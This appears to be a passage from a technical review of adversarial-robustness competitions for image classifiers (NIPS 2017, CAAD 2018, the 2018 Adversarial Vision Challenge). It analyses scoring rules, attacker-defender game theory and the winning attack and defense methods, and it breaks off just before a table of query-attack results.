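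Near-copies of the same attack were probably common in 2017. Sharma and colleagues say that most participants submitted the same kind of attack, an iterative gradient method run against an ensemble of public models. The winning team had trained its denoiser mainly on attacks of this kind, so each extra one in the pool was another attack it had prepared for.

### All-or-nothing scoring in CAAD 2018

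GeekPwn, a hacking contest in Shanghai, hosted the 2018 competition. Attackers again had no access to the defenses. Sharma and colleagues describe the rules as nearly identical to those of 2017, except that the perturbation limit was fixed at 32/255, twice the previous maximum, and an attack had about one second per image instead of five, on a faster graphics processor. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), who won the defense track, describe the change in scoring in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*. Cihang Xie had also led the team that came second in 2017 with random resizing.

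Each defense had to withstand 48 attacks on secret photographs. The winning entry withstood them on 50.6% of the images and the second on 40.8%. The rest of the more than twenty entries scored below 10%, many of them below 1%. According to GeekPwn (2018), second place went to the Tsinghua University team that had won in 2017 and third place to Sharma's team.

Sharma's defense scored 44.2% and 42.0% against the two strongest attacks in its designers' own tests, but below 10% in the contest. Another entrant may have had a much better attack, or the 48 attacks may have fooled the defense on different images. Only the all-or-nothing rule would lower a defense's score for the second reason.

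The winning defense also removes noise, but inside the network. The middle layers of an image classifier produce feature maps, which are grids of numbers that show where in the image the network has detected a given pattern. Xie and colleagues noticed that a barely visible perturbation causes strong activity in parts of these maps where the picture contains nothing relevant. They inserted blocks that replace the features at each position i with a weighted average of the features at all positions j:

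$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)}\sum_{j} w(x_i, x_j)\, x_j$$

Here x_i is the set of features at position i, the weight w depends on the features at the two positions, and C(x) rescales the sum. In the best version, w increases with how strongly two learned summaries of the features match. A small learned layer then processes the averaged features, and the block adds the result back to the original features so that the network doesn't lose useful detail along with the noise. Removing the learned layer reduced accuracy against a 100-step white-box attack from 45.5% to 36.8%, and the network failed to train when the original features were not added back.

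The training mattered more than the blocks. Xie and colleagues trained the entire network on images they altered with a 30-step gradient attack at a limit of 16/255. Training a 152-layer network without the blocks this way took 52 hours on 128 graphics processors.

"Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness" tested defenses against the five best attacks of 2017 at the 2018 perturbation limit, counting an image only if the defense classified it correctly under all five. The 2017 denoiser scored 0.04%. A plain 152-layer network with the paper's adversarial training scored 43.1%. Adding four denoising blocks raised that to 46.4%, and adding one after every residual unit raised it to 49.5%. The new architecture therefore added 6.4 points, and adversarial training accounted for most of the remaining gain over the 2017 denoiser.

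Two attacks, from the teams that placed fourth and fifth in the 2017 non-targeted track, caused most of the damage to the 2017 denoiser, which kept 13.4% without them. The fourth-placed team, iwiwi, had trained a neural network to turn photographs directly into adversarial examples, which have jigsaw-like patterns in place of fine texture. The other team smoothed the gradient across neighbouring pixels, according to the notes to its code, *kaggle nips 2017 adversarial attack*. Both methods produce perturbations unlike the fine-grained ones from ordinary iterative attacks, on which the denoiser had mostly trained. This gives some support to the idea that smoother perturbations are especially effective against it.

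The fall from 95.3% to 0.04% is not all due to the scoring rule, because four things changed at once:

- the rule, from an average to all-or-nothing;
- the limit, from a mixture of 4/255 to 16/255 to a fixed 32/255;
- the images, from photographs that the organisers had checked against a classifier to the ordinary ImageNet validation set, which is harder even without an attack;
- the attackers, from a mixed field of 145 to the five best.

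The 2017 results isolate the first of these. On the same images, with the same limits and the same attacks, the denoiser's score fell from 95.3% to 11.8% when the organisers counted only the worst attack. All-or-nothing scoring can't have given a figure higher than 11.8%, so the rule alone accounts for a drop of at least 83.5 points.

The perturbation limit also mattered. Members of the runner-up team reran the winning attack of 2017 under the contest's mixture of limits, and it fooled the denoiser 14.9% of the time. Sharma and colleagues ran it at 32/255, with seven steps instead of ten, and it succeeded 69.9% of the time. A larger limit would have lowered the denoiser's average as well, so how much of the drop each change explains depends on which change one makes first.

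The rule also doesn't explain why an adversarially trained network won in 2018. The adversarially trained baseline of 2017 scored only 1.9% against its worst attack, far below the denoiser, and a worst-attack ranking would have given first place to Moraes. The 2018 winner was a new kind of entry that took much more computation to train. With a limit of 32/255 and strong attacks, it might well have won under average scoring too. Against the weaker attacks and smaller limits of 2017, its low accuracy on unaltered images would have been a serious handicap.

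The new networks also had an advantage over the old one in the rerun. The leading attackers of 2017 had built their examples on some of the same classifiers that the denoiser protected, but nobody had been able to prepare against the networks that Xie and colleagues trained a year later. Xie and colleagues also attacked their own networks with full access to the weights, using 2,000 gradient steps. The plain network kept 39.2% accuracy, and the one with four denoising blocks kept 42.6%. These were targeted attacks, which are easier to withstand than untargeted ones, so the figures probably overstate the networks' robustness somewhat. They still rule out the attackers' unfamiliarity with the networks as the main reason for the 43.1%.

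### The case for averaging

An average score depends little on any single attack. If the organisers had dropped the attack that hurt the denoiser most, its 2017 score would have risen from 95.3% to 95.9%. Adding or removing one attack can change the two stricter scores by tens of points, and the ranking may then depend on whether some team finished its code in time.

The worst attack may also be an unusual one. Teams could enter both the attack and defense tracks. Sharma's team had an attack, a trained generator network, that pushed classifiers towards the label "jigsaw puzzle" whatever the photograph showed. The team therefore programmed its defense to give its second choice whenever its first was "jigsaw puzzle", which raised accuracy against that attack from 23.8% to 42.0%. In an average over 48 attacks, this gain would add only about 0.4 points. Under a worst-attack rule it could decide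 the contest, although the underlying networks are no harder to fool than before. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the gain was possible only because the defense had perfect knowledge of the attack.

All-or-nothing scoring also separates weak defenses poorly. When most entries score below 10% and many score below 1%, a few images determine their order. Averaging over attacks still distinguishes a defense that stops ordinary attacks from one that stops nothing, which helps a designer judge whether an idea has any merit.

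The two scores also describe different attackers. All-or-nothing scoring describes one who can try every attack on each image and needs only one to succeed. An attacker with a single attempt and no feedback can't know which attack will work on which image. The worst-attack score is closer to the best result that attacker could get, provided they know which attack is strongest.

The plain average is still a poor measure of security, because real attackers don't pick their methods at random from a list that includes weak ones. Averaging makes more sense for common corruptions, such as noise or blur, because nobody chooses them to fool the classifier. Croce and colleagues average over types and severities when they score classifiers on these corruptions. To measure adversarial robustness, they run a standard set of strong attacks and list in a separate column the lowest accuracy measured with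 this set or in any outside evaluation.

Some scoring rules fall between the two extremes. AIcrowd's *nips 2018 adversarial vision challenge robust model track* (2018) explains that the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge took the smallest successful perturbation over five attacks for each image, then the median over images. For the 2017 attacks, an outside analyst tried a method resembling PageRank, which ranks web pages by the importance of the pages that link to them. The iwiwi attack, fourth by average score, came first in that analysis, and its developers took this as a sign that it was especially effective against strong defenses. It was also one of the two attacks that broke the 2017 denoiser.

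*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) proposes a way to rank agents on many tasks that deals with the duplicates directly. Its method, Nash averaging, treats the evaluation as a game. In a robustness contest, one player would choose a defense to maximise accuracy and the other an attack to minimise it. Each defense's score would be its average accuracy under the attack player's equilibrium strategy, the mixture of attacks that player has no reason to change. Easy attacks and redundant copies would no longer bias the result.

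*Re-evaluating Evaluation* acknowledges that the organiser loses control over the weights under this method. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that a rule that ignores copies leaves no way to mark some tasks as more important than others, and that the ranking may end up depending on only a few tasks. Depending on a few tasks is less of a problem in a security contest than elsewhere, because one strong attack ought to outweigh a hundred weak ones.

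*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) proposes a gentler correction for benchmarks in general. The designer chooses a measure of similarity between tasks, and similar tasks share some of their weight. Applied to the 2017 competition, this would have reduced the influence of the many iterative attacks on the same public models. It would not have removed the influence of weak attacks that differ from one another. The organisers would also have had to decide what makes two attacks similar, and entrants could have disputed that decision.

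*MultiRobustBench* (2023) ranks the same 16 CIFAR-10 models on two leaderboards, one by average performance across attacks and one by worst-case performance.

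## When attacks and defenses are submitted at the same time

The 2017 contest closed its attack and defense tracks on the same day, 1 October, so neither attackers nor defenders knew which opposing submissions they would face. A defense could therefore rank high because attackers had guessed wrong about the defenses they would meet.

### What each side had to guess

The survey *SoK* (2024) distinguishes between attackers who know a defense and its parameters, those who know the method but not the parameters, and those who know only a set of defenses that might be in use. The attackers of 2017 were in the last group, but their set was fairly small because most defenders started from public classifiers. According to Sharma and colleagues, the winning attack team chose its surrogates mainly by how likely defenders were to use them.

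Correctly guessing which networks the defenses would use helped attackers much more when those networks were adversarially trained. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, tested an attack with a perturbation limit of 16/255 on networks inside and outside its ensemble. It fooled the two adversarially trained networks in the ensemble 87% and 84% of the time, and two outside it 63% and 58% of the time. It fooled ordinary networks at similar rates whether or not they were in the ensemble (92% to 97% for those inside and 92% for the one outside).

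The winning targeted attack depended almost completely on guessing which networks the defenses would use. Its designers found that images made to produce a specific wrong label did not transfer to other networks at all, so they attacked the networks they expected to face. For perturbation limits below 8/255, they put a third of the weight on the ordinary Inception v3 and two thirds on a single public network with ensemble adversarial training. The attack succeeded 40.2% of the time across all defenses. If it almost never succeeded on networks outside its ensemble, then roughly two fifths of the defenses, perhaps more, behaved nearly the same as one of a handful of public networks.

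In the 2017 competition, defenders could predict the attacks more easily than attackers could predict the defenses. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that a defender has a significant advantage if the attacker goes first. An attack procedure that doesn't depend on the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, and the defender can train a new model on samples from it. The attacks submitted in 2017 were secret, but the usual methods were public, and the winning denoiser team could generate its own samples. Attackers couldn't prepare for a new defense in the same way, because only its designers had access to it before the deadline. The shared deadline therefore gave defenders part of the advantage of moving second.

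### A game with two defenses and two attacks

An example with made-up numbers shows how much the order of moves can matter. A defender can enter either an adversarially trained model or a filter that cleans the image for an ordinary classifier. An attacker can enter either a generic attack built on public classifiers or an attack tailored to the filter. The table gives the defense's accuracy.

| | Generic attack | Attack tailored to the filter |
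|---|---|---|
| Filter | 95% | 5% |
| Trained model | 50% | 55% |

The tailored attack does slightly worse against the trained model because it spends part of its effort on a filter that isn't there.

If the attacker moves second and sees the defense, it uses the tailored attack against the filter, which then scores 5%, and the generic attack against the trained model, which then scores 50%. A sensible defender therefore enters the trained model. If the attacker moves first, the defender answers a generic attack with the filter and scores 95%, or answers a tailored attack with the trained model and scores 55%. A sensible attacker therefore commits to the tailored attack, and the defender scores 55%.

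When both move blind, the result depends on the share q of attacks that are tailored. On average, the filter scores 95 − 90q and the trained model scores 50 + 5q. The filter is ahead whenever

$$95 - 90q > 50 + 5q, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q < \tfrac{9}{19} \approx 47\%$$

In a pool of 145 attacks, as in 2017, the trained model has a higher average score than the filter only if at least 69 of the attacks are tailored to the filter. With ten tailored attacks, the filter averages 88.8% and the trained model 50.3%, although an attacker who knows about the filter can reduce its score to 5%. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a single tailored attack caps the filter's score at 5%.

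Attackers also have little reason to tailor. An attack's score is its average success over all defenses, so a tailored attack gains 90 points on every entry that uses the filter and loses 5 on every entry that doesn't. If s is the share of entries with the filter, tailoring raises the score only when 90s > 5(1 − s), or s > 1/19. In 2017, when there were 107 defenses, at least six would have had to use the same filter for tailoring to help. Tailoring an attack to a filter that only one team used would have lowered its average score by about four points, and the four best non-targeted attacks that year finished within 1.3 points of each other. A new and unusual defense is therefore unlikely to face tailored attacks, even if some attackers suspect it exists and could easily break it.

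No pair of choices in the table is stable, because one side can always do better by switching. The attacker's best response to the filter is the tailored attack, and the defender's best response to that is the trained model. The attacker then does better with the generic attack, which makes the filter the defender's best choice again. A stable outcome therefore requires both sides to choose at random. If the defender enters the filter with probability p and the trained model otherwise, expected accuracy is 50 + 45p against the generic attack and 55 − 50p against the tailored attack. These are equal at p = 1/19, where expected accuracy is about 52.4% whatever the attacker does. If the attacker submits the tailored attack with probability 9/19, the defender's two options also give equal expected accuracy. Together, these probabilities form a mixed Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can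 gain by changing its own probabilities alone.

The equilibrium value lies between the 50% that the defender gets by moving first and the 55% from moving second. Having the filter available raises a careful defender's result by 2.4 points, and that defender would use it about one time in twenty. A contest can put the filter 38 points ahead because the entrants are far from this equilibrium.

### Simultaneous and leader-follower games

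Researchers have modelled adversarial learning as a game since well before deep learning. According to *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022), Dalvi, Domingos, Mausam and Verma began this work with a simultaneous game between a classifier and an adversary. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) instead used a leader-follower game, which economists call a Stackelberg game. For example, an email provider commits to a spam filter, and the spammer takes the filter into account when writing new messages. This order of play is pessimistic for a defender who keeps the filter secret, as most email providers do, but worst-case accuracy assumes the same order.

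Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, give an example in which the order of moves changes everything. Half the data belong to class A and sit at 0 on a line. The other half belong to class B and sit at −1 or +1, equally often. An attacker can move any point by at most 1. One classifier recognises class B only on the left, and another only on the right, so each is 75% accurate without an attack. The outcome under attack depends on who commits to what:

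- If the defender commits to either classifier and the attacker responds, accuracy is 0%.
- If the attacker first commits to always pushing class A to the right, the defender picks the classifier that the push doesn't affect and keeps 50%.
- If the defender picks a classifier at random for each answer, accuracy is 25%, because the attacker has to push class A one way or the other and either push fails half the time.

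An attacker who also randomises holds accuracy at 25% even if the defender knows the attacker's probabilities. Meunier and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions on the loss, the value of the game is the same whichever side moves first, provided both may randomise. An earlier paper on the same problem, *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), concludes that no deterministic classifier can withstand every attack, because the game has no equilibrium without randomness.

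Contest entrants don't randomise in this sense, because each team submits one set of weights or one attack recipe. Even the 2017 runner-up, which used random resizing, only varied the input to a fixed network. The order of moves therefore matters in practice, even though it makes no difference in the theorem.

*Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) studies a blind contest from the attacker's side. The attacker can't see or query the target and knows only what class of models it belongs to. To guarantee as much as it can, the attacker looks for the attack that does best against whichever model in the class is hardest to fool. The paper approximates this attack by training a network to generate adversarial examples while a classifier learns to resist them. The class can be as wide as a family of architectures or as narrow as one known model. Information that narrows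 the class makes the attack easier, and one of the teams gave attackers such information in August 2017 by publishing its weights.

(Organisers can also combine the two orders. In *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* (2018), several learners commit simultaneously and a single attacker then responds to all of them. Language-model contests in which the attackers move second follow roughly this order.)

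### The published baseline

The network came from Tramèr and colleagues, who had developed ensemble adversarial training to fix a flaw in ordinary adversarial training. A model that trains on one-step attacks against itself can lower its loss either by becoming harder to fool or by bending its loss surface near each image so that the one-step attack goes in a useless direction. Tramèr and colleagues found the second effect in an adversarially trained Inception v3. The one-step attack at a limit of 16/256 made it misclassify 26.6% of images, compared with 69.6% for the network without adversarial training. When the attack first took a small random step, the adversarially trained network misclassified 64.8%.

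Their solution was to rotate the source of the perturbations, so that each training batch uses either the current model or one of several fixed networks. The model can't weaken perturbations produced by another network's gradients, so it has to learn to classify the perturbed images correctly. They tested three versions of Inception-ResNet v2 on 20 attacks transferred from networks not used in training. The worst of these attacks made the ordinary version misclassify 44.4% of images, the version with standard adversarial training 34.5%, and the new version 27.0%.

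This training was not meant to withstand an attacker who has the network's weights. Tramèr and colleagues report that iterative white-box attacks fooled the new networks about as often as the standard adversarially trained ones. Their theoretical guarantee covers future attacks only if those attacks are, on average, not much stronger than the ones used in training.

The network entered the first development round on 1 August and came first of 70 defenses with 95.3%, ahead of the runner-up's 89.9%. It scored 97.9% on the same photographs without any attack, so the pool of attacks lowered its score by less than three points. Tramèr and colleagues then published the weights (the download file is dated 18 August), and by their account most of the final submissions built on them. In the final round the same network, entered unchanged as the organisers' baseline, came 56th of 107 with 77.3%, and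 its accuracy against the most effective attack was 1.9%.

The two rounds differed in more than publication. The first used the development photographs and the final used the secret ones, but the organisers had collected and labelled both sets the same way, so the photographs probably explain little. The attack pool was also larger and better by October. Kurakin and colleagues report that submissions improved from round to round, and some of that improvement would have hurt any defense. The drop in rank also exaggerates the network's decline, because the final had 37 more entries and many of the entries that finished above the network contained it.

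Still, white-box attacks alone could account for the lost 18 points. If 28 of the 145 attacks had been as damaging as the worst one, the average would have fallen that far with no change in the others. At least three of the four best non-targeted attacks included the published network in their ensembles. The fourth-placed team also fed the network's gradients into its attack generator as hints, because the network was the strongest defense that anyone could download.

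Comparing defenses within the final round avoids the problem of comparing results from different rounds. Rafael Moraes and the runner-up both ran the published network after applying a random change to the image. Against the attacks that hurt them most, their defenses scored 53.6% and 25.2%, respectively, while the same network without the random change scored almost zero.

Yerkebulan Berdibekov's tests in the contest report show the effect of adding a median filter. The table gives the share of images that the published network misclassified with and without the filter in front of it. The perturbation limit was 16/255.

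| Networks the attack was built on | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 10.6% | 13.1% |
| Seven ordinary networks | 23.8% | 30.6% |
| Four adversarially trained networks, including this one | 94.4% | 30.6% |
| Nine networks of both kinds, including this one | 95.0% | 39.4% |

The filter made the network slightly worse against attacks built on other models. (The figures move in steps of 0.625 points, which suggests only 160 images, so the small differences may be chance.) It sharply reduced the success of attacks that used the network's own gradients, to the level of an ordinary transfer attack. The filter made the submitted defense differ from the copy that the attackers had downloaded, but it hardly protected the network from perturbations in general.

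### Development rounds

Kurakin and colleagues held three optional development rounds, on 1 August, 1 September and 15 September. In each round they ran all the submissions against each other and scored every team. They kept the final photographs secret, so teams could not tune their programs to particular images, but teams could still tune them to each other's programs.

A score from such a round gives some information about the opponents. If an attacker adds a network to the ensemble and the score rises, defenders are probably using that network or a similar one. The signal is weak because the score averages over every opponent and the field changes between rounds. Three scores are also very few compared with the 1,000 queries per image that Brendel and colleagues planned for the following year's contest, which also continually re-evaluated entries against the top five on the other side.

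Teams can also use scores to judge how strong their direct rivals are. In the CAAD 2018 development round, Sharma and colleagues' seven-step version of the 2017 winning attack came seventh. They concluded that they needed a much better attack and switched to a different method, which won the track.

Every development round gives both sides a chance to respond, so the contest becomes a repeated game. In the two-by-two example, players who always respond to the last round cycle from the filter to the tailored attack, the trained model, the generic attack and back to the filter. The defense that leads on the final day then depends partly on how many rounds there have been. Real attackers can't follow the cycle so closely, because they can see from a leaderboard that a defense is good but not how it works. For the 2017 baseline, though, they could learn how it worked from the weights, which were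 published six weeks before the deadline.

### Code carried into the next contest

The 2017 rules required entrants to release their code, and CAAD 2018 kept nearly the same format. Attackers in 2018 therefore had the full code of the best 2017 defenses and could test their attacks on them before submitting, but they still had to guess which of those defenses would be entered again.

Sharma and colleagues won the non-targeted track with a trained generator network, the kind of attack the fourth-placed team had entered in 2017. They seem to have used an existing trained network, since they explain that none was available for targeted attacks and that they lacked the resources to train one. The network had learned to produce perturbations of at most 16/255, which they doubled to reach the new limit of 32/255. On the development photographs, the doubled perturbations fooled the published baseline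 and random resizing 99.9% of the time each, and the denoiser every time. At the same limit, the shortened 2017 attack fooled random resizing 71.5% of the time.

Results on the targeted track show how much the attackers gained from the released defenses. With ten steps, the 2017 method produced the chosen label on none of the photographs against the denoiser and on 0.05% against random resizing. Sharma and colleagues blurred the gradients and resized the image at random during the attack, an idea from the runner-up's defense. Success rose to 62.0% against the denoiser and 58.4% against random resizing. The same attack succeeded 0.15% of the time against the team's own unpublished two-bit defense. That defense also discards far more of the perturbation than the other two, so secrecy is not the only reason for the difference. These rates count only the chosen label, and an attack that fails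 to produce it may still produce a wrong one.

Part of the improvement came from components the defenses shared. Two of the classifiers behind the 2017 denoiser came from Tramèr's group and were also in the attackers' ensembles. The random resizing defense used one of these two. Sharma's own defense used five public networks, and the team built its ensemble for the final targeted attack from the same five. The team dropped the ordinary Inception v3 because it expected few defenders to use that model.

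When many entries share a network, an attack on that network works against all of them. In the worked example, the share s is then far above 1/19, and attackers who want a high average should put most of their effort into the shared network. The entries built on it lose accuracy together, often on the same images, and their ranking depends on how well each one's additions disguise the network. Attackers can't target a defense with unfamiliar weights in this way. For example, the winner of the CAAD 2018 defense track had trained its own networks, and no attacker had a copy.

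## Contests that let attackers query the defense

An attacker who has no copy of a defense can still learn about it by sending it images and reading the answers. Brendel and colleagues designed the Adversarial Vision Challenge, held from July to November 2018, around this kind of attack. For each photograph, an attack program could send a defense up to 1,000 images of its choosing, and the defense returned only a label for each one. The organisers had also run a benchmark that gave attacks gradients and confidence scores, but they withheld both from this contest because defenders can easily mask them.

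### How the contest ran

The organisers used Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 photographs of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. Full ImageNet would have required too much computing time for many teams, and the images in CIFAR-10 are so small that even people often struggle to recognise them. The organisers collected the test photographs themselves and kept them secret.

Attacks had no perturbation limit, but each had to find the smallest change that made the defense give a wrong label. The organisers measured the change as an L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. According to Ecosyste.ms' *NIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge*, a copy of the notes to the organisers' software, they first scaled pixel values to run from 0 to 1. The best score on the leaderboard in AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)* is 1.600.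 Each image has 12,288 pixel values, so a change of that size, spread evenly, would move each value by about 3.7/255.

The defense track drew 352 participants, the untargeted attack track 96 and the targeted attack track 63. Teams could submit at any time, up to five times a day per track, and the system ran each new entry against the five best current opponents on 200 validation photographs. A team could in principle collect more than 500 scores before the deadline, compared with three in 2017.

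The organisers had proposed picking a new top five every two weeks, but they did so only twice before the final, freezing submissions for 72 hours each time. They ran every attack against every defense on ten photographs, dropped the worse half of the entries, and repeated this with more photographs until ten attacks and ten defenses remained. They then tested those on 200 photographs. With 100 attacks and 100 defenses, a full test would take up to two billion queries and 925 days on one graphics processor. The elimination rounds cut that to at most 82 days, but the organisers eliminated half of the entries based on only ten photographs. The final followed the same procedure, with 500 new photographs in its last stage.

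### Walking along the decision boundary

An attacker who receives only labels can't tell whether a small change has brought an image closer to being misclassified, because the label stays the same until the image crosses into another class. The Boundary Attack, which the organisers supplied as a baseline, avoids this problem by starting from an image that the defense already mislabels and moving it towards the original.

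Suppose an image has only two values, each measured as a change from the original image, which is at (0, 0). The defense mislabels every image whose first value is at least 1. The nearest adversarial example is (1, 0), at distance 1, but the attacker doesn't know that.

1. The attacker starts from a quite different picture at (3, 4), which the defense mislabels. The distance is 5.
2. The attacker moves in a straight line towards the original, checking the label along the way, and finds that the label becomes correct just past (1, 1.33). The distance is now 1.67.
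3. The attacker tries random sideways moves that keep the distance the same. A move to (1.2, 1.16) keeps the wrong label, so the attacker accepts it. That point is deeper inside the mislabelled region.
4. There is now room to move towards the original again, as far as (1, 0.96). The distance is 1.39.

Repeating the last two steps brings the image close to (1, 0). Shuyu Cheng and Yinpeng Dong, who came second in the untargeted track, combined the two moves so that each attempt costs one query. If x is the original, x̃ the current adversarial image and z a random direction, the next candidate is

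$$\tilde{x}_{\text{new}} = x + (1-\mu)\,d\,\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert_2}, \qquad u = (1-\mu)(\tilde{x}-x) + \sigma d\,\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert_2}, \qquad d = \lVert \tilde{x}-x\rVert_2$$

Here μ is the fraction by which the candidate shortens the distance, and σ sets the size of the sideways move. If the defense still mislabels the candidate, the candidate replaces x̃. Otherwise the attack draws another random direction. The attack raises μ when more than one in five recent attempts have succeeded and lowers it when fewer have.

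Masking the gradients with hard outputs doesn't help against this attack, because the labels stay the same and the attack ends at the same image. To slow the walk, a defender has to change the labels, for example by giving the network a boundary so ragged that the walk gets stuck in small pockets.

However, the walk typically needs hundreds of thousands of queries to match the best white-box attacks, according to *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018). Most random directions in a space of 12,288 dimensions are useless, so the contestants tried to guess better ones. Cheng and Dong drew only 300 random numbers, a 10 by 10 grid in three colours, and stretched them over the central 40 by 40 pixels, where the main object usually is. Brunner and Frederik Diehl, second in the targeted track, drew smooth, cloud-like patterns because the best defenses of 2017 had filtered out fine-grained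 noise. They also tilted each random direction slightly towards the gradient of a surrogate model.

### What the score measured

For a defense f, the score was the median, over the photographs, of the smallest distance that any of the five best untargeted attacks achieved:

$$\text{score}(f) = \operatorname*{median}_{k}\;\min_{a \in A_5}\; \lVert a(x_k, f) - x_k \rVert_2$$

A₅ is the set of five attacks. Each attack's output depends on both the photograph and the defense, whereas in 2017 every defense received the same altered images. Taking the minimum for each photograph makes the rule as strict as all-or-nothing scoring over the same five attacks.

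A score of 1.5 means that about half the photographs withstand all five attacks if the attacker may change them by less than 1.5. The contest therefore ranked defenses by the size of change at which accuracy falls to 50%, whereas earlier contests ranked them by accuracy at set limits. The two rankings can differ because one defense may resist small changes better and another may resist large ones better.

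Accuracy on unaltered photographs had a strong effect on the score. AIcrowd explains that if a defense mislabelled the original photograph, its distance for that photograph was zero. A defense that got more than half of them wrong scored zero overall. If c is the share it got right, the median falls at the point below which a fraction

$$\frac{c - 0.5}{c}$$

of its correctly classified photographs lie. For a defense that is 80% accurate, that is the 37.5th percentile of the distances for those photographs. For one that is 60% accurate, it is about the 17th, so the score depends on how well the defense protects its more fragile photographs. The second-placed team, which entered as Wilson, combined three networks mainly to win back some of the ordinary accuracy lost in adversarial training.

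### The winning defenses

All three leading defenses relied on adversarial training. Unlike the four best defenses of 2017, none of them filtered or randomly resized the image.

First place went to a team from the company Petuum and Carnegie Mellon University. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, describe its method, TRADES. They split a classifier's errors under attack into two parts: the images it gets wrong anyway, and the images it gets right but that lie so close to a boundary that an allowed change can push them across. TRADES trains against each part with its own term:

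$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert \le \varepsilon} L(f(x), f(x'))\Big]$$

The first term trains the model to predict the correct label y for the original image. The second trains it to give the same answer for the original and the most disruptive altered version x′, whether or not that answer is right. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training uses only altered images with their correct labels and has no separate setting for balancing these two goals.

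Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness with a line divided into strips of width ε, labelled alternately positive and negative. A classifier that labels every strip correctly makes no errors on unaltered points, but an attacker who can move a point by ε can always push it into the next strip. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but no attack can raise its error rate. On CIFAR-10, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 lowered a small network's ordinary accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7% and raised its accuracy under white-box attack from 26.5% to 50.6%. The contest entry was a weighted sum of the outputs of three networks trained with TRADES, with half the weight on the largest.

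Zhang and colleagues report a lead of 11.41% over the runner-up "in terms of mean ℓ2 perturbation distance". Brendel and colleagues and AIcrowd both state that the official score was a median, so 11.41% may not be the official margin. The two measures can rank defenses differently. For example, if the smallest distances for one defense on five photographs are 0, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and for another they are 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 3 and 4, the first has the higher median (1.0 to 0.95) but the second has the higher mean (1.93 to 0.84). TRADES came first on both measures, so only the size of its lead is in doubt.

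The other two teams trained with the contest's attacks in mind. The Wilson team included adversarial examples built on other networks and stopped altering each image as soon as it fooled the attacked model, so attack strength varied from image to image. The third-placed team, Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann, trained on the closest adversarial example their attack could find, up to an L2 distance of 2.0. The contest also measured L2 distance.

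### Transfer attacks with a few queries

The organisers wanted the contest to produce better decision-based attacks, which they considered much harder to defend against than transfer attacks. But the leading attacks still relied heavily on transfer.

Rony and Hafemann won the untargeted track by computing two attacks on each of eleven surrogate models, which gave 22 directions in which to perturb the image. For each direction, their program queried the defense to find how far the image had to move before its label changed. It kept the smallest perturbation and used a boundary walk only to refine it. They found that adversarially trained surrogates gave much better directions than ordinary ones.

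The Petuum team won the targeted track while using the defense's answers even less. According to the team's published outline, the program builds three adversarial examples on the team's own TRADES networks, checks which of them fool the defense, and submits the one closest to the original image, without any walk. The same approach with a different surrogate came third in the untargeted track.

The boundary attacks also relied on transfer from other models. Cheng and Dong started theirs from an image transferred from the organisers' adversarially trained baseline, and Brunner and Diehl took gradients from two of the baselines. With only 1,000 queries, an attack starting from a random point would have used most of them getting as close to the original image as a good transferred image already is.

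Queries improved even these attacks by letting each one adjust its perturbation to the defense it faced, which was impossible in 2017. An attacker with 22 directions to choose from can use feedback to find the best one for each photograph and defense, instead of choosing one in advance. The attacker also doesn't have to guess how strong the perturbation should be, because the program can stop when the label changes.

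### How the winners fared under white-box attack

After the contest, Brendel and colleagues ran four gradient-based attacks with full access to the three winning defenses and two of the baselines. The winners had clearly beaten the baselines in the contest, but their advantage carried over to these white-box tests only "to a small extent". This may be partly because the baselines' weights were public. At least two of the leading attacks used a baseline as a surrogate, so in the contest the baselines faced something closer to a white-box attack than the winners did. The later tests removed that difference by giving the attacker the weights of all five models.

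Outside the contest, TRADES held up well. Zhang and colleagues compared a TRADES network for CIFAR-10 with one trained by Mądry and colleagues' method, at a limit of 0.031, about 8/255. The TRADES network came out ahead under both kinds of access:

| Attack | Mądry and colleagues' method | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from an ordinary network | 84.4% | 87.6% |
| Transfer from a network trained by the other method | 66.0% | 70.1% |
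| White-box, 20 steps | 47.0% | 56.6% |

Zhang, Yu and colleagues published the TRADES network and invited others to attack it. On their leaderboard, its accuracy under attack fell from 56.61% in their own test to 53.08% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and to 52.92% under the best attack submitted by December 2020. It lost 3.7 points in well over a year of public attacks, whereas PixelDefend lost about 65 points when researchers attacked it properly. The published network isn't the contest entry, which combined three networks trained on different photographs, but the result suggests that the method's robustness was mostly real.

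### What a budget of 1,000 queries hides

A contest that limits queries can rank a defense as more robust because its adversarial examples are harder to find, even if they are closer. Suppose defense P's nearest adversarial examples are at a distance of 2, and an attack finds them within 1,000 queries. Defense Q's nearest are at a distance of 1, but the boundary around them is so irregular that the same attack reaches only 3 in 1,000 queries and needs 20,000 to reach 1. A contest with a 1,000-query limit would score Q at 3 and P at 2, although an attacker with 20,000 queries could fool Q with a perturbation half the size that P requires.

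Brunner and colleagues' tests show how much an attack's success rate can rise beyond 1,000 queries. They attacked an undefended ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, and tried to make it assign a specified wrong label while keeping the altered image within an L2 distance of 25.89 from the original, which is equivalent to changing every pixel value by 0.05. The table gives the share of 1,000 photographs on which each method succeeded.

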